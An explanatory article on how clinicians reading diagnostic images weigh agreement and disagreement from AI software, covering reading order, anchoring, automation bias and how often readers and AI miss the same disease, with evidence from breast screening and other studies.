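# How clinicians use agreement and disagreement from AI systems when reading diagnostic images

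## How images are read, and what the AI adds

Diagnostic images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, photographs of the skin and digitised slides of tissue. Radiologists interpret scans, pathologists interpret tissue, and dermatologists interpret images of skin. In some hospitals, the radiographers who take the images also interpret some of them. Anyone who interprets these images is called a reader. Many readers now work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses the same image and returns its own result. That result may match or contradict the reader's interpretation, and the reader has to decide how much weight to give the agreement or disagreement.

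### What a reader does

The reader first searches the image for anything abnormal, or for the one thing the referring doctor asked about. The reader then works out what each finding might be: a white spot in the lung may be a tumour, a scar or a blood vessel seen end-on. After that, the reader decides what to do next (a biopsy, another scan in six months or nothing) and writes a report for the doctor who treats the patient. This can be quick. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a median reading time of 25 seconds in Norway's breast screening programme.

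Readers miss things at every stage. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early experiment in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at or near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still got it wrong. An arrow pointing at the nodule would help a reader who never looked there, but it might do much less for one who had looked and judged the spot harmless.

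*Error and discrepancy in radiology* divides errors differently, classifying 60–80% as perceptual, where the radiologist did not identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect, and 20–40% as cognitive, where the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged it. The two sets of figures differ partly because a written report does not record where the radiologist looked.

A wrong yes-or-no reading is either a false negative, which misses disease and delays treatment, or a false positive, which reports disease that is absent and may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Readers' error rate depends heavily on which images are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of about 4% in ordinary practice but 33% on films that contain an abnormality. These figures are compatible because ordinary practice includes many normal images.

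### Second opinions before AI

A second opinion is another judgment on the same case, sought or supplied to check the first. Everyday second opinions are informal. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow calls over a colleague, who hears the patient's history, looks at the image, says what the shadow probably is and explains why. Only cases that worry someone get a second opinion this way.

In much of Europe, two readers interpret every breast screening mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles any disagreement. In the United States a single reading is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Programmes also differ on whether the second reader knows the first reader's opinion. British systems allow the second reader to look it up, although readers who work without knowing each other's opinions recall more women for further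 tests and detect more cancers.

In Norway, two radiologists read each examination independently. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the examination to a consensus meeting. Hovda and colleagues report that in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, the programme recalled 3.2% of women, and it found cancer in 0.63%.

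Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed Norwegian screening records for 487,118 women between 2006 and 2017. Cancer was much more likely when both radiologists had flagged a woman's mammogram. The programme found it in about 16% of those cases, compared with about 2% when only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram. But the women flagged by only one radiologist accounted for 697 of the 3,024 cancers, so a programme that recalled women only when both radiologists agreed would have missed nearly a quarter of the cancers it found.

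Agreement that nothing was wrong is harder to interpret. The study included 911 interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed in the two years after a screening that had not found them. Both radiologists had scored 735 of these women as normal. About 437,000 women had two normal scores, so fewer than 2 in 1,000 of them developed an interval cancer. Among women whom the consensus meeting had discussed and dismissed, the figure was nearly 4 in 1,000. Not every interval cancer was a reading error. Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which only 20–25% of such cancers were visible on the previous mammogram, even to reviewers who knew the outcome.

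### What the AI system supplies

An AI result is the system's output for one image. In mammography this is often an outline around a suspicious area, with a score for how suspicious it is. Other systems produce a heatmap (a colour overlay on the regions that most influenced the output), a label such as "fracture", a measurement, or a draft report. *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (Drogt, 2024) lists the tools at a Dutch university hospital, based on interviews from 2020 and 2021. Software there counted dividing cells on tumour slides, looked for clots in the lung arteries, measured the prostate and estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. A pathologist can recount cells by hand, but the bone-age estimate was harder to verify, since the radiologist checked only whether the software had outlined the joints correctly.

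An AI's score counts as agreement or disagreement with a clinician only once someone has set a cut-off for a positive result. A score of 40 out of 100 can be positive at one hospital's cut-off and negative at another's.

Hospitals show readers the AI result at one of three points. In second-reader use, the reader studies the image alone and forms an initial reading before opening the AI result. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes this as the approach of many approved products. In concurrent use, the AI's marks are on the screen while the reader studies the image. In first-reader use, the software analyzes the images first, and the reader then reviews the candidate findings it has picked out. A 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, noted that makers had validated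 most commercial products for second-reader or concurrent use, and that no product was yet licensed for use in which the radiologist checks only the AI's findings.

A milder way of putting the software first is to have it sort images before a person reads them. Some systems move scans with a suspected emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the worklist. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial summarised by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, so a person still read every image.

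Screening programmes have also tried other roles for AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review from January 2026, found studies in which the software replaced the second reader and others in which it only annotated the image for the human readers. The British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, withheld the AI result from both readers and from the third reader who settled their disagreements. The result was used only when the readers had decided against recall but the AI result favoured it. A panel of senior readers then reviewed the images with the suspicious regions marked.

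AI results can arrive later than planned. Antonopoulos, in the *RSNA 2025 Daily Bulletin*, describes a network of 20 Swiss imaging centres that had run nearly 400,000 studies through AI tools. Only one in five AI results was available before the radiologist reported the scan.

AI software differs from a colleague giving a second opinion, though people often describe it that way. It produces a result for every image it processes, so disagreements arise even in cases where the reader had no doubt and would not have asked a colleague. It also usually gives no reasons, because most of these systems are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of example images and do not normally reveal how they reached an output. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the reader's predicament to Knowable Magazine in 2026 with a question that a colleague could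 answer: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". The software's scope can also be narrow, so a tool built to find lung clots does not assess a tumour beside them.

There is still a good case for using AI, because it tends to make different mistakes from human readers. Human errors often come from perception, fatigue or distraction, whereas AI errors tend to arise when images differ from those the system learned from or when the answer depends on context. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) argues that these errors overlap only partly, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. The reader still makes the final decision, and Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend treating AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report.

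Most of this happens in radiology. In June 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains*, which draws on a census that every UK radiology department answered. Three-quarters of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% the year before; 58% used it to pick out features on scans and 11% to draft reports. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of surveyed neuroradiology departments in the United States used AI, mostly for stroke. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* covers a survey of 215 breast radiologists, about 47% of whom had cancer-detection software.

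Such figures are a poor measure of daily use, since a department with one tool for one kind of scan counts as a user. Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of physicians across all specialties used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. In *Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice* (November 2025), 7.2% of ophthalmologists used AI tools regularly and 24.4% occasionally.

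### Agreement and accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the evidence treated as the truth, such as a biopsy or what happened to the patient later. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that a reader or system calls positive. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that a reader or system calls negative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans come from patients with the disease, and that an AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

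| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| AI negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the positive results are false alarms, while only about 1 in 80 negative results is a miss. These proportions depend on how common the disease is. At the Norwegian screening rate of about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same system would raise roughly 99 false alarms for every 5 cancers it flagged.

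When interpreting an image, the reader has an initial reading and an AI result, but no such table. The reading and the result combine in four ways.

| | AI positive | AI negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reader positive | Agreement. If the disease is absent, both have raised a false alarm. | Disagreement. Either the reader has raised a false alarm or the AI has missed disease. |
| Reader negative | Disagreement. Either the reader has missed disease or the AI has raised a false alarm. | Agreement. If the disease is present, both have missed it. |

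When the reader and the AI disagree, the reader knows that one of them is wrong, but agreement gives no warning when both are wrong. If they get a case wrong in the same way, they have made a shared error, and the AI result is a false confirmation because it supports a mistaken reader. Nobody can tell a false confirmation from a true one until a biopsy comes back clear or a cancer appears. Real cases can be messier, since the reader and the AI may both call a scan positive because of different spots.

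This is why readers can't measure how often the AI is right by comparing its results with their own readings, even over thousands of cases. The system in the first table is wrong on 100 scans out of 1,000. If a reader is also wrong on 100, but on none of the same scans, the two disagree 200 times and are right whenever they agree. If they are wrong on the same 100 scans, they never disagree, and 100 of their 1,000 agreements are wrong. The system and the reader are each 90% accurate in both cases. The reader may well prefer the software that never disagrees, even though it would catch none of the reader's errors.

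A hospital can tell the two situations apart only with a reference standard, however it collects one. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would talk to a radiologist who accepted 99 out of 100 results from a tool known to be 95% accurate. That check is sensible, but it works only because someone has already measured the tool's accuracy.

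### What different studies can show

Interviews show what clinicians believe they do and why. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues conducted 43 interviews with clinicians at a Brisbane hospital before, during and after it introduced a tool for chest CT. Over that time, some clinicians came to use the software as a secondary safety check, a change that a single round of interviews could not have tracked. Naicker and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for relying on one round of interviews, fewer than 20 people or hypothetical cases. However, clinicians' accounts of using the software as a safety check do not show whether it caught any errors.

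Observation is a more direct way to study how radiologists work. A researcher in the reading room can note which results a radiologist opens, ignores or shows to a colleague, including habits the radiologist would never think to mention. Observation is slow, so it covers few sites, and people may behave differently when watched.

Usage logs cover every reader, but they record only clicks and times, so they can't distinguish a long reading spent thinking from one that was interrupted. Single readings in the Norwegian screening database were recorded as lasting from 0 seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes. Hovda and colleagues excluded those over ten minutes, assuming that the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out.

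In a reader study, clinicians read a fixed set of cases for which researchers know the correct answer, often with and without the AI. Researchers can then count how often a correct AI result helped a reader avoid an error and how often a wrong one misled them. The setting is artificial, though. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one such study in which 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, half of which contained a malignant nodule. Clinicians may not read these images as they would in a screening programme that finds cancer in 6 women out of 1,000, and no patient depends on their answers. Trials in routine care such as MASAI do involve real patients, but their main results describe a whole workflow and don't show why a particular reader accepted or rejected a particular mark.

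## Reading first or seeing the AI result first

An AI result can check a reader's judgment only if the reader formed that judgment first. If a radiologist decides that a chest X-ray looks normal and then finds that the software has marked nothing, the X-ray has had two separate readings. A radiologist who first sees that the software marked nothing may search less carefully, and the two readings then match partly because one influenced the other. Psychologists call this pull towards the first piece of information anchoring. It can also affect a human second reader who looks up the first reader's opinion, as British breast screening systems allow.

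### The order radiologists describe

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people in Thailand about software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Eleven were radiologists who had used such software for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. The other ten were specialists in AI for medical imaging.

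Several radiologists said they review the original film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI result, and then go back to the film to compare the two. The last step can be brief. One radiologist with 18 years of experience said that if the AI flags the area she is already worried about, "then we're done", but that she investigates any other area it marks.

Many of the radiologists wanted the screen to let them read the image before seeing the AI result. They asked for a heatmap that stays hidden until they click, and that they can switch on and off over the original image. One added that this depends on the hospital's settings. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong recommend showing the original film first, but one of the AI specialists warned that even one extra click is too many for a doctor who repeats the task 100 times.

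The four steps come from 20- to 30-minute interviews with experienced users, and nobody observed them reading images. They therefore describe what these radiologists believe they do. Participants also said that less experienced readers rely on the AI more readily, but the study included no novices to test this.

### Comparing the two orders

An older experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), tested the order directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars read the same 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, they marked 33 possible findings as present or absent, estimated how likely each one was, and noted whether they would want a colleague's opinion on it. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red triangle marked any that scored 60% or more.

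Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI results together with the image. The other eight had to enter provisional answers before they could reveal the AI results and revise those answers. The reference standard was the majority opinion of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier. Fogliato and colleagues favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed, which made the task harder.

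| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after provisional answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
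| Second opinions wanted on findings the AI had not flagged but the radiologist called present | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The gap in the first row is small partly because only 7% of the findings were present, so most matches were on findings that were plainly absent. The anchoring is easier to see around the 60% cut-off. Findings scored 58% and 62% are almost equally likely according to the AI, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI results with the image reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for radiologists who had answered first. Those who answered first changed very few answers after seeing the triangles, so most of their increase probably came from real differences between the findings, and the larger increase in the other group is the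 sign of anchoring.

The effect was mainly in minor findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it as present at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%). For other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%.

Seeing the AI's result first did little to improve radiologists' accuracy, although the AI alone scored 94% and outperformed both groups. Seeing the result first led radiologists towards the AI's answer whether that answer was right or wrong, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

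Answering before seeing the AI result protected the eight radiologists in that group from some of the AI's errors, but it also kept them from using many of its corrections. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The agreement and accuracy rates imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained.

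The provisional answers were also weak evidence that the radiologists had committed to a judgment, because every box started at "no" and the radiologists left about three-quarters of their likelihood estimates at the default of 0%. The software would have recorded the same "no" whether a radiologist had ruled a finding out or never considered it.

Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow people down but found no measurable slowdown. Individual speeds varied too much for a study of 19 people to settle the question, with the fastest averaging just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six. But the group that answered first was less inclined to say the AI had made them faster, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, against 4.2 in the other group. They may have spent so little time on the AI results because people dislike reopening a decision that feels finished.

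The requests for second opinions are harder to interpret. Radiologists who saw the AI result first were more likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They wanted one on 22% of the critical findings that they saw and the AI had not flagged, compared with 9% for those who read the images first. When they and the AI both called a finding present, they wanted one less often than the other group (1% against 3%). Fogliato and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists who saw the AI result first considered it more seriously. It could equally mean that agreement with the AI led some of them to stop checking.

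Earlier experiments with lay participants, which Fogliato and colleagues review, gave mixed results. One found that people predicted slightly better when they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, another found that they relied less on wrong advice, and a third found no difference. The veterinary study is more relevant because its participants were experts doing a version of their own job, but they had only one image per animal and no medical history, and their answers didn't affect treatment.

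### Where readers look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025), 12 breast screening radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms both unaided and with an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a camera in front of the screen tracked infrared light reflected from the radiologists' eyes.

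The radiologists read 150 mammograms. Hall (2025) reports that they looked longer at the regions containing lesions when they had the AI. Their AUC was also 4% higher with the AI. AUC measures how well a reader's suspicion scores separate cancers from other cases across all possible cut-offs. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ.

Readers miss some abnormalities because they never look at them or look too briefly, so looking longer at a lesion should help. But AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and colleagues saw a possible route to automation bias, which means following an automated result when the reader's own evidence should have led elsewhere. If the AI's marks direct the reader's eyes, unmarked tissue may get less attention, including any cancer the AI has missed. Gommers and colleagues compared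 reading with AI to reading without it, so their study can't show how much of this an initial unaided search would prevent.

### When the AI drafts the report

Reading first is hardest to maintain when the AI writes a draft report. When the AI only marks a spot on a mammogram, the reader still has to decide what the spot is and how to describe it. A draft report already contains that interpretation and description, and it usually lists what is normal as well. The reader then has to notice a wrong sentence among many correct ones and anything the draft omits.

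Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on a small scale in *NV-Reason-CT*. The chipmaker NVIDIA led development of the model, which writes reports on chest and abdominal CT scans, and the developers ran the test themselves. Two radiologists, each with more than ten years of practice, read ten scans without help. After a short distraction, they reviewed each scan again with the model's written reasoning and a draft they could copy and edit. Average reported time fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13.

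Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that memory and reading order may have influenced the benefit, since the radiologists always read each scan unaided before reading it with the draft. Doing both readings would take about 39 minutes per scan. The halved time would apply only to a radiologist who skipped the unaided reading, which the study did not test.

The same problem affects the radiologists' opinions of the tool. They nearly always agreed strongly that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, with an average rating of 4.95 out of 5. These ratings are reassuring about drafts that arrive after an initial reading, but they are weak evidence about drafts that arrive before one. The model also processes only a fixed-size crop of the scan at a time, so it cannot report a tumour outside the crop, and a radiologist who begins with the draft gets no prompt to look there.

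On November 30, 2026, Aidoc, which sells imaging AI to hospitals, announced results from a much larger comparison. It tested First Read, a still-investigational product that drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had started as AI drafts. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the rate of discrepancies they judged likely to matter clinically was 2.4% with the drafts and 4.4% without them for CT, and 3.3% with and 4.8% without for chest X-rays.

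These preliminary figures are the best argument here for showing radiologists the AI result first. Independent reading is only a means to fewer errors, so if radiologists who edit drafts make fewer errors, patients lose nothing. But the reviewers gave another opinion on each report, which is weaker evidence than a biopsy or later follow-up, and a reviewer who starts from a finished report can anchor on it too. Error rates in finished reports don't show whether the radiologists had studied the images before opening the drafts. Aidoc also has a commercial reason to favour a short reading, because it promotes First Read as a way to reduce time spent on both reporting and interpretation, and a full unaided reading would use up some of the time saved.

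### Independence against time

There is little evidence that showing AI marks or heatmaps first saves time. Neither the veterinary experiment nor the mammography study found a difference in reading time. In a usability test that Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite, AI assistance added 14 seconds to chest X-ray reporting, mostly because radiologists were reviewing heatmaps, though the increase was not statistically significant. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are real. A hospital that buys this kind of software to catch missed disease therefore loses little time by having readers look at the images first.

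The choice is harder for drafts because much of their appeal is the time they save. As a compromise, the radiologist could note the main findings before opening the draft, then use it for the wording. For systems that show the AI result immediately, Fogliato and colleagues suggest requiring either a written explanation or a second radiologist's review when a reader disagrees with the AI on a critical finding. That would make readers think harder about disagreements, but it would not stop them from agreeing too easily.

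Local staffing also matters. For *It depends*, Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) worked with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya, and concluded that designers need to fit AI tools to the clinic, the reader's expertise and the situation. Two of the Kenyan sites employed a single radiologist. The AI may be the only second opinion on site in such clinics, which makes it more important to keep the radiologist's own reading separate from the AI's.

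A rule that clinicians read the image before seeing the AI result can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. Software that moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of the worklist reveals its result before the radiologist opens the scan. An AI overlay may be on by default, or the report window may already contain a draft. Even clinicians who read the image first can start to skim it because they know the AI result is one click away.

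Timestamps would reveal the clearest cases of radiologists not reading the image first. If a radiologist regularly opens the overlay two seconds after opening the X-ray, they have not made a proper initial reading. A longer gap doesn't prove that they have, because they may have been on the phone. It is safer to have radiologists record their initial reading in a blank field before the AI result appears. In Norwegian breast screening, this would add almost no work because radiologists already score each breast from 1 to 5. The record would also show how often readers change their answers after disagreeing with the AI. A figure close to zero would suggest that they hardly consult it.

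When AI drafts the reports, hospitals need to count the drafts that radiologists sign unchanged. They also need a measured error rate, because an unchanged draft may be correct. If an audit against a reference standard finds serious errors in 4 of every 100 drafts but radiologists change only 1 in 100, at least 3 in 100 reach the referring doctor with a serious error. A hospital could also withhold the draft for a random sample of scans and compare the reports. If radiologists report small fractures less often when given a draft that tends to omit them, they are probably reading the draft before the image.

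## What clinicians conclude when the AI agrees

When the AI agrees with a radiologist's initial reading, the radiologist usually feels relieved and moves on to the report. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes this among chest radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans at a large American hospital. One said of scans on which the software found nothing, "Any time that happens, it puts a big smile on my face". Another felt "very comfortable" reporting that there were no nodules when the software hadn't found any either. Breast radiologists at the same hospital moved on to the report just as quickly.

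The relief is understandable, because it is hard to be sure that a scan is clear. A chest CT can show hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone, and two ribs can obscure a real nodule. A radiologist who finds a nodule can measure it and compare it with an older scan, but one who finds nothing could always scroll through the images again, so the AI's empty result gives them a reason to stop. Such agreement was also fairly unusual at this hospital, where the tools of the time contradicted the radiologists in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

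The AI and the radiologist can also agree that something is abnormal, as they did for the Thai radiologist who said "then we're done". Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong found that such agreement reinforced radiologists' first interpretation. But agreement about one spot is little evidence about the rest of the film.

*Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 staff at a Swedish hospital. One radiologist said the software took over tedious work in which "it's easy to miss something", and another said it could make newcomers more confident in their answers. A technologist praised it for rarely flagging a false finding. That is a good reason to take its marks seriously, but clinicians can't infer from it how often the software misses disease, which is what matters when it marks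 nothing.

Radiologists may be less critical of an AI system's negative results than of its positive ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined routine use of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries, and found that radiologists accepted its negative results more readily.

### When agreement is good evidence

Clinicians can reasonably take an AI's agreement to mean that they are probably right only if the AI is accurate on that kind of image, it makes mostly different mistakes from theirs, and they formed a judgment before seeing its result.

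An AI's accuracy can vary from one group of patients to another. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues analysed 24,427 screening mammograms from Johns Hopkins in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026). The software rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Among ordinary cases rated elevated, 13.6% had cancer. The figure was only 5.5% for women who had had breast surgery and 4.9% for those with a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample. An elevated rating therefore gives much less support to a radiologist's suspicion of cancer if the woman has had breast surgery.

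Reading the image first keeps the AI from influencing the reader, but both can still make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an experiment outside imaging, shows how often this can happen. In one arm, the software generated diagnoses that the physicians never saw. It was wrong in 47 of those consultations, and the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Much of the overlap in errors seems to have come from the cases themselves.

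Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, as expected when some inputs are harder than others. Some diagnostic images are also harder to read than others. If a patient doesn't take a deep breath during a CT scan, for example, the reader and the AI both get a blurred picture of the lungs.

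Some AI systems can also be influenced by the clinician's opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial of a large language model. The model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. A chatbot that has been told what the radiologist thinks can be influenced in this way, but software that analyses only the image can't.

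### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose that 2% of the patients whose scans a radiologist has read as negative still have the disease. The AI then returns a negative result as well. The risk that remains is:

**remaining risk = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × c)**

Here *p* is the risk after the radiologist's negative reading, which is 2%, *m* is the share of the radiologist's missed cases that the AI also misses, and *c* is the share of disease-free patients whom the AI also calls negative. The numerator represents the patients both missed, and the denominator represents everyone both called negative.

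The simplest way to estimate *m* is to assume that the AI's published sensitivity applies to these patients. An AI with 88% sensitivity misses 12% of cases, so *m* would be 12%. If its specificity is 86%, *c* is 86%, and the remaining risk is about 0.3%. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients with negative readings, 200 of whom have the disease, under this assumption and two others.

| | Missed by both | Correctly cleared by both | Remaining risk |
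|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 88%, specificity 86%, with unrelated misses | 24 | 8,428 | 0.3% |
| Same AI, but it misses 60% of the cases this radiologist misses | 120 | 8,428 | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 92%, with unrelated misses | 100 | 9,016 | 1.1% |

If the misses of the AI, which has 88% sensitivity, are unrelated to the radiologist's, its agreement cuts the risk of missed disease to about a seventh of what it was. If the AI also misses 60% of the cases this radiologist misses, the risk falls by less than a third. Agreement from an AI that finds only half of all disease would be more reassuring than that, as long as it also finds half of the cases this radiologist misses. If the AI with 88% sensitivity missed every case the radiologist missed, its agreement would provide no reassurance.

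Published sensitivity is the wrong measure here because it averages over all patients with the disease, most of whom the radiologist would have found anyway. If a radiologist finds 900 of 1,000 patients with the disease, an AI could find 840 of those 900 but only 40 of the 100 the radiologist missed. Its sensitivity would be 88%, as published, but it would miss 60% of the cases where the radiologist needed help.

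The underlying mistake is treating two opinions as independent when they draw on the same evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. A radiologist who does this counts that evidence twice, once in the initial reading and again when the AI agrees. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. They still benefit from the AI if its information overlaps little with their own. At moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse even though its results are informative, and only a sufficiently capable AI helps. At high overlap, the combination of person and AI is never the best choice.

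The model also implies that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it uses the same sources of information. By that reasoning, a better network reading the same X-ray would make fewer errors but still share much of its evidence with the radiologist. A different scan or an additional view could add more evidence.

Radiologists seem to make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found that professional radiologists neglected the dependence between their own information and the AI's prediction. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which makes them less reassured when the AI agrees. So not every radiologist is necessarily too reassured by agreement, and for some the two errors may roughly cancel out.

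### How often readers and AI miss the same disease

The best evidence on what both AI and clinicians miss comes from breast screening, because programmes can follow women and see who later develops cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied AI software to past examinations from the Norwegian programme. The 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. At that cut-off, the AI missed 62% of the interval cancers, close to the 60% in the worked example.

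Ambinder and colleagues found a bigger gap when they checked whether the AI had marked the cancer itself. It had marked 172 of the 187 cancers that the radiologists found, but only 3 of the 18 they missed. In another 7 of those 18, it rated the examination intermediate or elevated but marked a different part of the breast. These radiologists had the AI results available, though. If a mark helped a radiologist notice a cancer, that cancer was counted as found, so the gap would probably be smaller for radiologists working alone.

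Both studies also include cancers that nobody could have seen. Nine of the 18 in the American study were found on MRI scans of women at high risk. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and judged the images of 19 to be truly negative. The AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46. Missing a tumour that was invisible or had not yet formed is hardly an error, but a negative AI result doesn't rule out such a tumour.

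AI results look better when the sample is limited to cancers that readers should have seen. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, included 12 interval cancers. Expert reviewers judged that radiologists had missed five of them, and the AI had marked all five and given them its highest score. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an AI can catch cancers that radiologists should have seen but missed.

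A Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, found that the AI and radiologists each made mistakes the other had avoided. Among 120 interval cancers with the highest AI score, 25 had an AI mark in the right place and showed signs that radiologists might have spotted at screening. Among 24 cancers that radiologists had found despite a low AI score, five were clearly visible to the reviewers. These examinations were chosen for their AI scores, so the proportions don't apply to screening as a whole.

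In *Reply to*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) tabulate 1,508 readings by 109 physicians who had to decide whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Because there were only two possible answers, a physician and an AI that were both wrong gave the same answer. The AI was wrong in 29% of the readings that the physician got wrong, and in 15% of those that the physician got right.

In Wies and colleagues' data, the AI and the physicians shared 150 errors, when about 100 would be expected if their errors had been unrelated. The researchers describe the two as independent because the physicians gave their first diagnoses without AI advice, but diagnoses made separately can still be wrong on the same cases.

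Agreement was still useful. The physicians were wrong in 34% of readings on their own, but when they and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, it was wrong only 15% of the time. If the physicians' errors had been unrelated to the AI's, that figure would have been about 11%.

### Experiments on agreement and confidence

Agreement from an AI can make a reader who is wrong less likely to reconsider. In the melanoma study, when the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as a physician, the physician repeated it in 131 of 150 readings. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong physician, physicians changed 199 of 359 diagnoses. Physicians also abandoned 58 diagnoses that both they and the AI had got right. The two rounds of readings were at least two weeks apart, so some of these changes may have occurred because people don't always give the same answer twice.

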